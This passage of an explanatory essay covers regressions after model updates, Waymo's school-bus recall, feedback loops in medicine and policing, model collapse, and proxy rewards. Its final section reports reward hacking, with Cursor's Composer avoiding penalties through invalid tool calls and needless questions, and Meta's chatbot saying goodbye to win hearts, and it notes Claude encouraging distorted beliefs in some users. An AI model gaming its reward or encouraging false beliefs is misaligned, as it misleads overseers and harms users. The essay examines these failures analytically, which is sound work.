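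If the two versions' failures were unrelated, about 79 of version B's 80 failures would be new on average, because version A failed only 1% of the scenarios. Compared with that, version B has kept much of version A's behaviour. But if a company reports only the total failure rate, outsiders cannot tell how many of the failures are new.

Keeping the old training data does not prevent negative flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) considers developers who return to the same starting model and train it on the old and new data together, which rules out forgetting in the usual sense. The new model is more accurate, but its negative flip rate is still high. Negative flips can also occur without new data. According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), a model with a different network design,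 trained on the same data, can make fewer errors in total and still misclassify cases the old model got right. This fits D'Amour and colleagues' finding that one training process can produce many different predictors that score about the same.

Adding categories makes negative flips especially likely. If developers teach a vision system to recognise mobile libraries as well as buses and lorries, the new category has to fit between the existing ones. This shrinks the margins between neighbouring categories, and some buses that the old version recognised may be misclassified. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* adds that in extreme cases the flips include examples that the system classifies with high confidence, for instance because of a shortcut. Developers who review only the uncertain cases would miss these flips.

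Some flips happen by chance. Two programs that guess at random on yes/no questions will produce negative flips on 25% of them, because the old one is right half the time and the new one is wrong half the time. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the flips they would expect from guessing. They also argue that averages are misleading even when both counts are accurate, since remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting another. Similarly, a car's safer driving at roundabouts does not make up for more dangerous driving near a child at a bus stop.

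Test totals also don't reflect how often each situation occurs. If each of the 50 repaired scenarios comes up once a month across a fleet and each of the 30 newly failed ones comes up twice, the update removes 50 failures a month and adds 60. The repaired scenarios could equally be the more frequent ones, and then the update would be even better than it looked.

New failures are also a problem because nobody has planned for them. A company can keep its machines away from situations it knows they handle badly. In 2026, for example, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the construction-zone fault recorded by NHTSA. Remote operators and members of the public may also have learned to allow for the old faults. An update that replaces 50 known failures with 30 unknown ones therefore removes some of the protection these precautions provided.

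### What went wrong in Waymo's school-bus update

Waymo's school-bus fault arose from an interaction between two of the cars' rules, one for staying stopped at school buses and another for not holding up priority vehicles. Both rules are sensible. For example, a robotaxi should move if it is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out.

The rules came into conflict when the August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the software sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car out of the way, as its designers intended.

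The August change may have improved prediction on average, but Waymo's filing includes no scores for either version. Comparing the forecasts with what other vehicles did next might not have revealed the fault, because the harm came from how another part of the software used those forecasts. Waymo would have needed to test the whole system beside a stopped school bus, in the circumstances that led the software to classify the car as being in the way.

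Since Waymo's November fix, the car no longer prioritises getting out of the way over remaining still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. As Waymo describes it, this resolves the conflict but does not necessarily correct the prediction, so a car might still wrongly predict that it is blocking a bus but not act on it. The same release included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so it is hard to attribute any later change to one of them.

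Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. By then, all 3,067 vehicles had the new software. For software faults like this one, a recall can be a formal record of a repair the company has already made, rather than a request for owners to bring in their cars.

Waymo did not explain why it changed the prediction method, which may or may not have been a response to errors in the field. The case is therefore good evidence that an update can make a harmless feature dangerous, but not that learning from mistakes caused the problem.

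### Were there other faults?

Some evidence suggests that the August release was not the only cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases that Atlanta's public schools had counted since May, three months before the release. The article doesn't date each case, so only one or two may have come before August. Waymo says its engineers found the fault in October while analysing an increase in the rate at which its cars passed school buses with their stop arms out, which implies that this sometimes happened before the increase.

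The incident that prompted the federal investigation also took place in Atlanta, on 22 September. NHTSA describes a car that approached a school bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, past the crossing arm and close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the bus's other side, past the stop arm. Waymo dates the first known event of the recalled fault to the same day, but says the car slowed to 5 mph. The two accounts may describe the same incident or different ones. NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

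Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin's school district, told School Transportation News that some Waymo cars passed a bus without stopping at all. The fault in the recall affects cars that were "stopped or stopping" and then set off again. A car that never stopped must have had a different problem, such as failing to recognise the bus or its signals.

The counts are also consistent with some incidents having a cause other than the recalled fault. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, a 24 November email to Waymo, NHTSA official Tanya Topka (2025) cited a letter from the Austin district listing 19 incidents and asked whether Waymo had developed a suitable fix. Waymo later tied 12 citations to the recalled fault. Even if all 12 were from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 incidents would not be among them. This doesn't prove that the seven had another cause, because some may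 not have led to a citation.

### Why did violations continue after the fix?

Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In a memo to Waymo dated 20 November, the district's lawyer counted five violations since 5 November. Both statements can be true, because Waymo began installing the fix on 5 November and did not finish until 17 November. A car that passed a bus on 10 November may still have been running the old software.

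The delay can't explain violations after 17 November. A district official told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year as of 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Early that month, according to School Transportation News, the district supplied seven school buses from different manufacturers for Waymo to test its software. Waymo brought two cars for the four-hour session. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations", Hafezizadeh said.

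Four hours with parked buses might not be enough. The session would have given Waymo examples of different buses and their lights, which would help if its software had trouble recognising them. But a staged test with a few vehicles can include only some of the traffic, weather and road layouts that cars meet on a school run, and it would do little to prevent mistakes by the people who advise the cars.

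On 12 January 2026, a remote assistance agent wrongly told a Waymo car that the bus in front of it did not have active signals. According to the NTSB, the Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Four human drivers passed the bus before the agent replied, and then the Waymo passed it, followed by a fifth human driver. Nothing in this account suggests that the software had identified the car as blocking the bus. The software responded correctly until the agent gave it the wrong answer, although the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

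Any tally of violations would count this incident against the November fix, but a perfect repair of the August fault would not have prevented it. It is unclear whether the November release made cars ask for help more often around school buses. If it did, it would have moved some of the risk from the software to the remote agents. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

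Austin's figures give a rough indication of whether the fix helped. The district counted 19 violations in about three months up to 20 November, then five more by mid-January, over eight weeks that included the Christmas holidays. The pace therefore fell by perhaps a third to a half, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. The number of Waymo trips in the city may also have changed. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* refers to a television report that Waymo had just expanded its service area there.

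Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, made a stronger claim when he said that the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). The article includes no figures to support this. Cameras on Austin's 519 school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by drivers of all kinds, far more than Waymo's 24, but there are also far more human drivers. A fair comparison would divide each number by how often those vehicles met a stopped bus. In its information request, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had done so.

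Meanwhile, the district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed its changes had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. A pause would have protected children during those hours even from violations caused by faults the software fix did not address.

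### The federal recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo reported that every affected car had the fix. The query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

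The claim that "most" incidents came after the fix is also less damaging than it sounds, because the period after the fix was longer. Eight weeks passed between the first event that Waymo tied to the fault and the last car's update, and about 19 more passed before the end of March 2026, after which Waymo reports no citations. If incidents had occurred at a constant rate, about 70% would have come after the fix. A bare majority would therefore mean that the weekly rate had fallen by more than half, while 90% would mean that it had risen.

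This calculation is only illustrative, because NHTSA's count may cover a different period and include incidents that did not lead to a citation. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total confidential. NHTSA has also not given the exact share, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. Even if it fell sharply, the November release did not remove the problem, since a complete fix would have left few or no later incidents.

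Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. If accurate, this is the best evidence so far that the problem has diminished, because the period includes the end of one school year and the start of another, though it also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on someone recording the violation, and Koopman argues that many incidents go unrecorded where school buses have no cameras. That is less of a concern in Austin, where every bus in the district has cameras.

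According to SicurAUTO.it's *Sorpassi pericolosi a scuolabus*, Waymo also said it looked forward to working with the regulator on recall processes for driving software that continues to learn and improve. Waymo has very likely installed further releases since November 2025, so a car that passed a bus in February may have been running software that differed in many ways from the original fix. A violation could mean either that the fix was incomplete or that a later update undid part of it.

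In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for details of each incident that could distinguish between these explanations, including the software version, any contact with remote assistance, and a reconstruction of how the car had predicted the movements of other road users. If a car running the November software or a later version had again set off because its software had determined that it was blocking the bus, the fix was incomplete or an update had undone it. If the car never recognised the bus, the cause was a different fault, possibly one that existed before August. If violations became more common with one release, investigators could reasonably suspect that Waymo had introduced a regression while trying to improve the software.

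## How does a system's own behaviour distort the data it learns from?

If a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus and nobody reports it, the car's log shows an uneventful trip. If the developers treat uneventful trips as examples of good driving, they train the next version to pass stopped school buses too. This can happen even if nobody gives the system an inaccurate rating or tampers with its data.

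A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Outcomes can be missing as well as mislabelled. For example, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a "sampling feedback loop", in which decisions change who appears in later data. If a product works poorly for non-native speakers, they may stop using it, and the developers then have fewer examples to help them improve it for those speakers.

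Medicine can have such feedback loops without any software. According to *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis*, studies of diagnosed cases shape how doctors understand a disease, and that understanding shapes whom they diagnose next. If doctors believe that a disease rarely affects women, they may test few women for it, find few cases among them and take this as confirmation.

### How a miss can enter the record as a success

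Suppose a hospital uses a program to check X-rays for fractures, and sends patients home if the program finds none. When the program misses a fracture, the record says "no fracture". Staff discover some of these misses later, for instance because a patient comes back in pain, and correct the label. The developers then retrain the program on the latest records. A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, describes what could happen:

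m(next) = m0 + (1 − c) × m(now)

Here m(now) is the share of fractures that the current version misses, m0 is the share that a version trained on perfect labels would miss, and c is the share of misses that staff find and relabel. The term (1 − c) × m(now) is therefore the share of fractures that are missed and not corrected, which the next version learns to miss too.

The table compares two hospitals that both start with a miss rate of 5%. The recorded rate counts only the misses that staff find.

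| | First version | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff find 20%: actual miss rate | 5% | 9% | 12.2% | 14.8% | 25% |
| Staff find 20%: recorded miss rate | 1% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 5% |
| Staff find 80%: actual miss rate | 5% | 6% | 6.2% | 6.24% | 6.25% |
| Staff find 80%: recorded miss rate | 4% | 4.8% | 4.96% | 4.99% | 5% |

The miss rate stops changing at m0/c, which is 25% for the first hospital and 6.25% for the second. If staff found no misses, the rate would rise by five percentage points with each retraining until the program missed every fracture.

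While the rates are changing, the hospital that finds fewer misses looks safer in its own records. Eventually both hospitals record a miss rate of 5%, although one program misses four times as many fractures as the other. Neither hospital could discover this difference from its records alone. A radiologist would have to re-read a random sample of all the X-rays, including those the program had passed.

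The formula assumes that m0 and c stay constant, that the developers train only on the latest records, and that every uncorrected miss adds exactly one miss to the next version. A real system can miss fewer fractures than the formula predicts, because a few wrong labels often have little effect when many similar cases are labelled correctly. It can also miss more, if training on a wrong label makes the program miss similar fractures that the old version caught. The share of misses that staff find would probably vary too, since subtle fractures are harder for people and software to detect.

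### Why patrols can keep returning to the same area

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers then discover crimes mainly in the places they visit, and those discoveries become new records.

Suppose patrols start evenly divided between area A, where a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time, and area B, where it does so 11% of the time. Area B then produces 52.4% of the discoveries, which is its correct share. But if B receives 52.4% of the next patrols, it produces 54.8% of the next discoveries, because it now has more patrols as well as a slightly higher discovery rate. If each round of patrols were divided according to the previous round's discoveries, B would receive over 90% of them after 25 rounds.

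*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a version of this process in which the records also keep older discoveries. It represents the records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the only officer goes. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour joins it. The paper proves that if the areas' crime rates are 10% and 11%, the process will, with probability 1, eventually send the officer only to the area with the higher rate.

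Even when two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run division of patrols between them depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn begins with one ball of each colour, every division is equally likely, so the software might end up sending 80% of patrols to one of two identical areas.

The researchers then simulated patrols in Oakland, California. They filled the urn with historical drug-crime records and used separate estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. Of two areas with many recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where officers go, reduced the error but did not remove it.

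One remedy is to discard a larger share of the crimes that officers discover in the areas they visit most. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. With equal crime rates, each area then contributes 9% of the possible records (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9), so the extra patrols no longer count as extra crime. In the urn simulations, this led to roughly the right division of patrols.

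Ensign and colleagues also tested the remedy on PredPol, a program then in use in Los Angeles and other US cities. They ran their copy 300 times, each for a simulated year, and retrained it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the remedy, its predictions varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right division. The remedy made them fluctuate around the right division, though they were still noisy.

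These are simulations, so they do not show how far patrols drifted in any real city. The remedy also assumes that officers' discoveries and residents' reports both reflect true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work otherwise, and they cite considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime. Discarding discoveries corrects for how often officers visit an area, but not for how they behave there.

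### When a false alarm comes true

In policing, the loop mainly affects which events officers see, but in medicine a prediction can also change the event itself. Suppose a program wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die whatever doctors do. The doctors believe it and switch to palliative care, which relieves suffering but does not try to cure. The patient dies, so the wrong prediction looks correct in the data.

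Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated how a program's wrong predictions can distort the data it later learns from. They used the records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the program wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed that patient's label from "survived" to "died" before the next retraining. With the original labels, a program retrained over the years did much better than one trained only once, but with the changed labels it did worse.

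The usual test score, AUC, did not reveal the damage. In one experiment, the program at first gave false alarms for 20% of the patients who survived. That share kept rising over 50 updates, while the AUC stayed about the same. AUC is the probability that a program gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so it depends only on how the program ranks patients. If retraining raises everyone's predicted risk, the ranking stays the same, but more survivors end up above the alarm threshold.

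The false-alarm rate also depended on how the researchers retrained the program. It rose fastest when they adjusted the program on only the newest batch of data, as a system that learns online might do, and more slowly when they included all the earlier data. Retraining on only the past year's records was among the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital had recommended it because it adapted fastest to a new records system. A developer who follows that advice helps the program cope with outside changes but makes it more vulnerable to its own errors.

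False alarms rose more slowly when doctors trusted the program less often. Adam and colleagues also propose treating it as a warning sign if the program seems to detect a larger share of deaths after deployment than before. Developers would normally welcome this increase, but it could mean the program is causing some of the deaths it predicts.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022) tests possible remedies in the worst case, where every false alarm is recorded as correct. Raising the alarm threshold so that the initial false-alarm rate was 9% instead of 19% improved long-term performance, even though the higher rate gave the best score at the start. Simple programs also deteriorated less than complex ones when the initial false-alarm rate was 20%. The most complex network performed best when its errors didn't affect the data, but because it could fit fine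 detail, it also fitted the false labels more closely.

Cleaning up the labels afterwards proved difficult. Three methods of finding corrupted labels in a data set on credit risk did no better than guessing. Random errors stand out because similar cases have different labels, but labels that a program has corrupted all err in the direction the program already favours, so they look consistent. On the hospital data, the most effective method was to discard every new case in which the program had predicted death, including those it had predicted correctly.

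Both studies are simulations, and real doctors do not follow every recommendation. Evidence from actual use is scarcer. Adam and colleagues cite an analysis by Malik, which found that automatic valuations on the property website Zillow amplified errors in house prices, particularly by pushing prices up after an overestimate. This is plausibly because buyers and sellers use the valuation when they agree on a price, which then becomes data for later valuations.

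### When a correct warning spoils the data

A program's correct warnings can also distort its training data. Suppose it detects a pattern of test results that often precedes death, doctors treat the patient intensively because of the warning, and the patient survives. The record then shows the pattern followed by survival. After enough cases like this, retraining makes the program underestimate the risk, and doctors who rely on the new version may treat the next such patient less intensively.

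If a system warns that a patient is likely to die and the patient does, the warning may have been right, or doctors may have given up on someone who could have lived. If the patient survives, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the treatment may have worked. A hospital record that omits whether doctors acted on the warning isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Adam and colleagues mention a program that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more intensively.

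Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the effect with data from 130,000 patients. In one experiment, they set the program to detect 90% of deaths and assumed that 5% of its correct warnings led doctors to prevent a death, the lowest nonzero rate they tested. After a single retraining, the program's specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly gave no alarm, fell from 44% to 27%.

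Successful treatment caused only part of this decline. The researchers also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the program correctly rated as low risk died because staff neglected them, which added misleading deaths to the data as well as misleading survivals. In the version of the study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, specificity fell by between 9% and 39% of its original value after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

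One program's success can also distort the data another program learns from. Vaid and colleagues simulated a program that warned of kidney injury, which can lead to death. The program prevented some of these injuries and therefore some deaths, and a new program trained to predict death from the same records then lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. The developers of the second program might not know that the first had influenced their data.

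The researchers tried marking the patients whose care had changed because of a prediction, and tried removing them from the training data. Both methods helped, but neither fully restored performance, perhaps partly because removing patients whom doctors treated because of a warning leaves too few high-risk patients in the sample. Both methods also require hospitals to record when a prediction changed a decision, as the researchers recommend. Liley, Emerson and colleagues describe a more general form of the problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. If doctors already act on one risk score, a new score trained on the resulting data will be miscalibrated when it replaces the old one, meaning that its predicted probabilities won't match how often the events happen.

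### Why an accurate prediction can still harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, consider a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer because of its side effects. It builds a program that predicts who will survive for six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who would have benefited most.

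The following figures are invented, but they show how this would look to the hospital. Before the change, every patient received radiotherapy.

| Tumour | Survive six months with radiotherapy | Survive six months without it | Survival before the program | Survival after the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 68% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The program's predictions now separate the two groups better, because the difference in survival has grown from 30 to 50 percentage points. A hospital that monitored only this separation would conclude that the program was working well, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours were dying within six months.

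Conversely, if a hospital that previously treated nobody starts giving an effective treatment to patients at high risk, more of them survive and the program's AUC falls. This fall is a sign of success, and retraining the program to restore its old accuracy could undo the benefit. The same change in AUC can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

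The researchers proved these results for a simple case with two groups of patients and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one. They then simulated many combinations of treatment effects and found that the AUC of harmful programs could rise by more than 0.1 under ordinary conditions. They also proved that, in their setting, a program whose probabilities are well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes, and so was useless for making decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that accuracy is the wrong main measure for such programs. Developers need to know how patients fare with the program compared with how they would have fared without it.

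### When does repeated retraining settle down?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a forecast that a patient will die can change the patient's treatment, and therefore whether the patient dies. Retraining the model on these outcomes may not keep it accurate, because the new version's predictions can change the outcomes again.

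Let θ stand for a model's weights and D(θ) for the data that appear when that model is in use. At each step, the developers choose the weights that have the lowest average error on the latest data:

θ(next) = the weights with the lowest average error on D(θ(now))

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same weights, so that retraining on the data the model helped to create changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

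ε < γ/β

The number ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the model influences the data, as the largest change in the data per unit change in the weights. γ (gamma) measures how sharply the average error rises as the weights move away from the best ones, and β (beta) is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the error changes as the data or the weights change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if this factor is below 1. If the factor is above 1, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and retraining may swing the model back and forth.

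The X-ray formula works similarly. The gap between the current and final miss rates is multiplied by 1 − c each time, so the miss rate settles faster when staff correct more misses.

The theorem applies only when the error has a single lowest point and rises steeply enough in every direction around it. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition. Several models that affect the same people can also disturb each other's data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, cites work in which such systems range from stable to chaotic.

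Perdomo and colleagues also showed that, under their conditions, the stable model has nearly the lowest possible error on the data it produces. But low prediction error doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The first X-ray program, for example, settles at a miss rate of 25%, and retraining keeps it there.

An extreme example makes the difference clearer. Imagine a hospital that distributes care so that each patient's real chance of survival always equals the forecast. If the program forecasts 50% for everyone, half survive and the forecast is exactly right. Retraining leaves it at 50%, although a forecast of 90% would have been just as accurate and would have saved many more lives. (Here the factor εβ/γ is exactly 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee, and every forecast is stable.)

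Choosing the forecast with the smallest error wouldn't help either. The average squared error is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.09 for a forecast of either 90% or 10%, but nine in ten patients die with the 10% forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can pass demanding tests of calibration on the outcomes it influences and still have the highest possible error on them, as the 50% forecast does here.

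*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that all machine learning in practical use changes what it measures, and that institutions should keep examining and adjusting it instead of aiming for a stable equilibrium. This argument is philosophical and doesn't contradict the theorem, but it implies that the hospital has to decide separately what outcome it wants, since the mathematics only describes where retraining will end up.

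### Why correction by an independent expert helps

A system's own behaviour can also improve its training data by adding situations that human demonstrations lack. Driving software that learns by imitating a human trains only on situations the human got into, and a skilled driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road. If the software makes a small mistake and the car drifts, it has to respond to a view it wasn't trained on and may make a larger mistake.

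Suppose the software has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making its first mistake at each step, and after that gets every step wrong because the situations are unfamiliar. On average, it gets about 4.9 steps wrong over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as many for a trip twice as long. Errors grow roughly with the square of the trip's length (quadratic growth). If the software could recover after each mistake, it would average only 0.1 errors over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

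Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works as follows:

1. The developers train the software on recordings of an expert.
2. They let the software drive, possibly sharing control with the expert at first, and record the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each situation with the action that they would have taken there.
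4. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new version.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4.

If the software drifts towards the edge of the road, the expert labels that view "steer back", so the next version learns how to recover. The researchers proved that errors grow only in proportion to the length of the trip, as long as the software can learn to match the expert's labels and one mistake does only limited damage, so the guarantee is of little use if the first mistake is a fatal crash. They tested the method on a racing game, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

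DAgger has a feedback loop, since the software's behaviour determines which situations enter the training data. This is useful because training matters most for the situations the software reaches. The expert supplies the label whatever the software did, so the loop doesn't reinforce errors. In the X-ray example, the program's own decision becomes the label unless someone happens to notice a mistake. If an expert correctly labelled every case, c would rise to 1 and the miss rate would stay at 5%.

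It also matters which errors are corrected. Adam and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of halving the number of false alarms that corrupted the data, which were raising the threshold for an alarm and correcting a random half of the false alarms. The program deteriorated less with random corrections. Raising the threshold removes only the false alarms about which the program was least confident, whereas random corrections also include mistakes it made with high confidence.

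The expert also has to be independent in practice. Adam and colleagues warn that seeing a prediction may bias a doctor, and suggest recording the doctor's opinion before and after the prediction is shown, for a random selection of patients. Software that labels its successor's data is not independent. An independent expert can still be wrong, as the remote agent in Austin was about the school bus. But if experts' mistakes are unrelated to the software's, they are less likely to reinforce its existing errors.

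But doctors can't always supply the missing label. A radiologist can look at an old X-ray again, but nobody can observe whether a patient who died in palliative care would have survived with treatment. A system could gather some evidence by occasionally choosing an action at random, which researchers at Google have recommended for other kinds of software. Adam and colleagues think hospitals would reject random choices because two similar patients might receive different recommendations.

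### Training on a model's own output

Language and image models can influence their future training data more directly, because people publish what the models produce and developers later collect it from the internet along with human work. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining a deployed model on this mixture can make it more useful but also amplify its biases.

The amplification depends partly on how the model chooses its outputs. Suppose that 60% of the nurses in a collection of pictures are women, and a model has to guess the nurse's gender when a picture is unclear. If it always gives the most likely answer, it labels every unclear picture "woman", and the next training set overstates the share of women. If it answers "woman" only 60% of the time, the share stays about the same. Consistent with this, research has found that models whose outputs resemble random samples from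 the training data were often better calibrated and more stable.

Rare cases can also disappear from the data. If 1% of a data set concerns a rare disease and a model generates only 100 examples from it, there is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A later model trained only on such a set could not learn about the disease. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output lose rare cases first and later produce distorted or repetitive results. They called this model collapse.

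Researchers disagree about whether keeping the original data prevents model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that collapse occurs mainly when each generation's output replaces the earlier data. When they added the new output to the original data instead, the error stayed below a fixed limit in a simple mathematical model, and their language models did not deteriorate in the same way. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues then showed that, in another simple model, even a small fraction of generated data can stop performance from improving as the data set grows.

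These results are compatible because an error can stay below a limit and still be higher than it would have been with real data alone. Similarly, in the hospital simulations by Adam and colleagues, retraining more often did little additional harm when they kept all the original records, but much more when they discarded old records as new ones arrived. The original data dilute the false labels without correcting them. They also contain no examples of diseases, treatments or road layouts that appeared later, so a developer who relies on them to keep a model stable still needs reliable new labels to keep it up to date.

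## What happens when the feedback rewards mistakes or comes from attackers?

Companies that need new labels often get them from users, whose reactions arrive constantly and cost nothing. But a thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer, and a click only that something caught their attention. Both are proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the developers want.

The absence of a complaint is an even weaker proxy, because people don't complain about mistakes they haven't noticed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.048% of them, it found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief with Claude's encouragement. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most said they still held the belief rather than expressing regret, and some thanked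 Claude. A developer who treated gratitude as a sign of a good answer would have trained the next version to encourage such beliefs too.

### How training exploits a proxy

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions, a formula or another model gives each one a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The algorithm uses only the score, so it also strengthens any behaviour that raises the score without serving the score's purpose, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

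Cursor's Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, shows how much depends on the formula. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

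This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when acceptance is less likely than that. Cursor released a new version and collected users' responses to it every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

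That is an improvement, but the formula doesn't include whether the code works. If 60% of programmers accept a suggestion with a hidden bug, it scores 0.35 on average, while a correct but unfamiliar suggestion that only 20% accept scores −0.05.

For Composer, Cursor also tracks whether edits stay in the customer's code, which is a better proxy because programmers may delete a bad edit later. Composer still learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid tool calls and asking unnecessary questions. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues argued that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because real users object to hacks that would only raise the score in a simulated test. But hacks are harder to get away with only when users notice them and the reward penalises them, and Composer's reward did not penalise the questions.

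### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

Users of Meta's AI chatbot mark about 0.1% of its replies with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart and used its predictions as part of the reward for the chatbot. The rest of the reward came from models that scored helpfulness and safety. The researchers compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

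| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The chatbot therefore began to end conversations. In some cases, the version that weighted hearts most heavily said goodbye turn after turn to a user whose messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

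The 28% rise amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, but the training changed the chatbot's tone for everyone. Users who never leave hearts may have liked the more cheerful tone or found it tiresome, but the number of hearts doesn't measure their reaction.

The model predicted hearts accurately. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But hearts measure only part of what makes a reply good. For instance, the model gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing.

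### Why OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o

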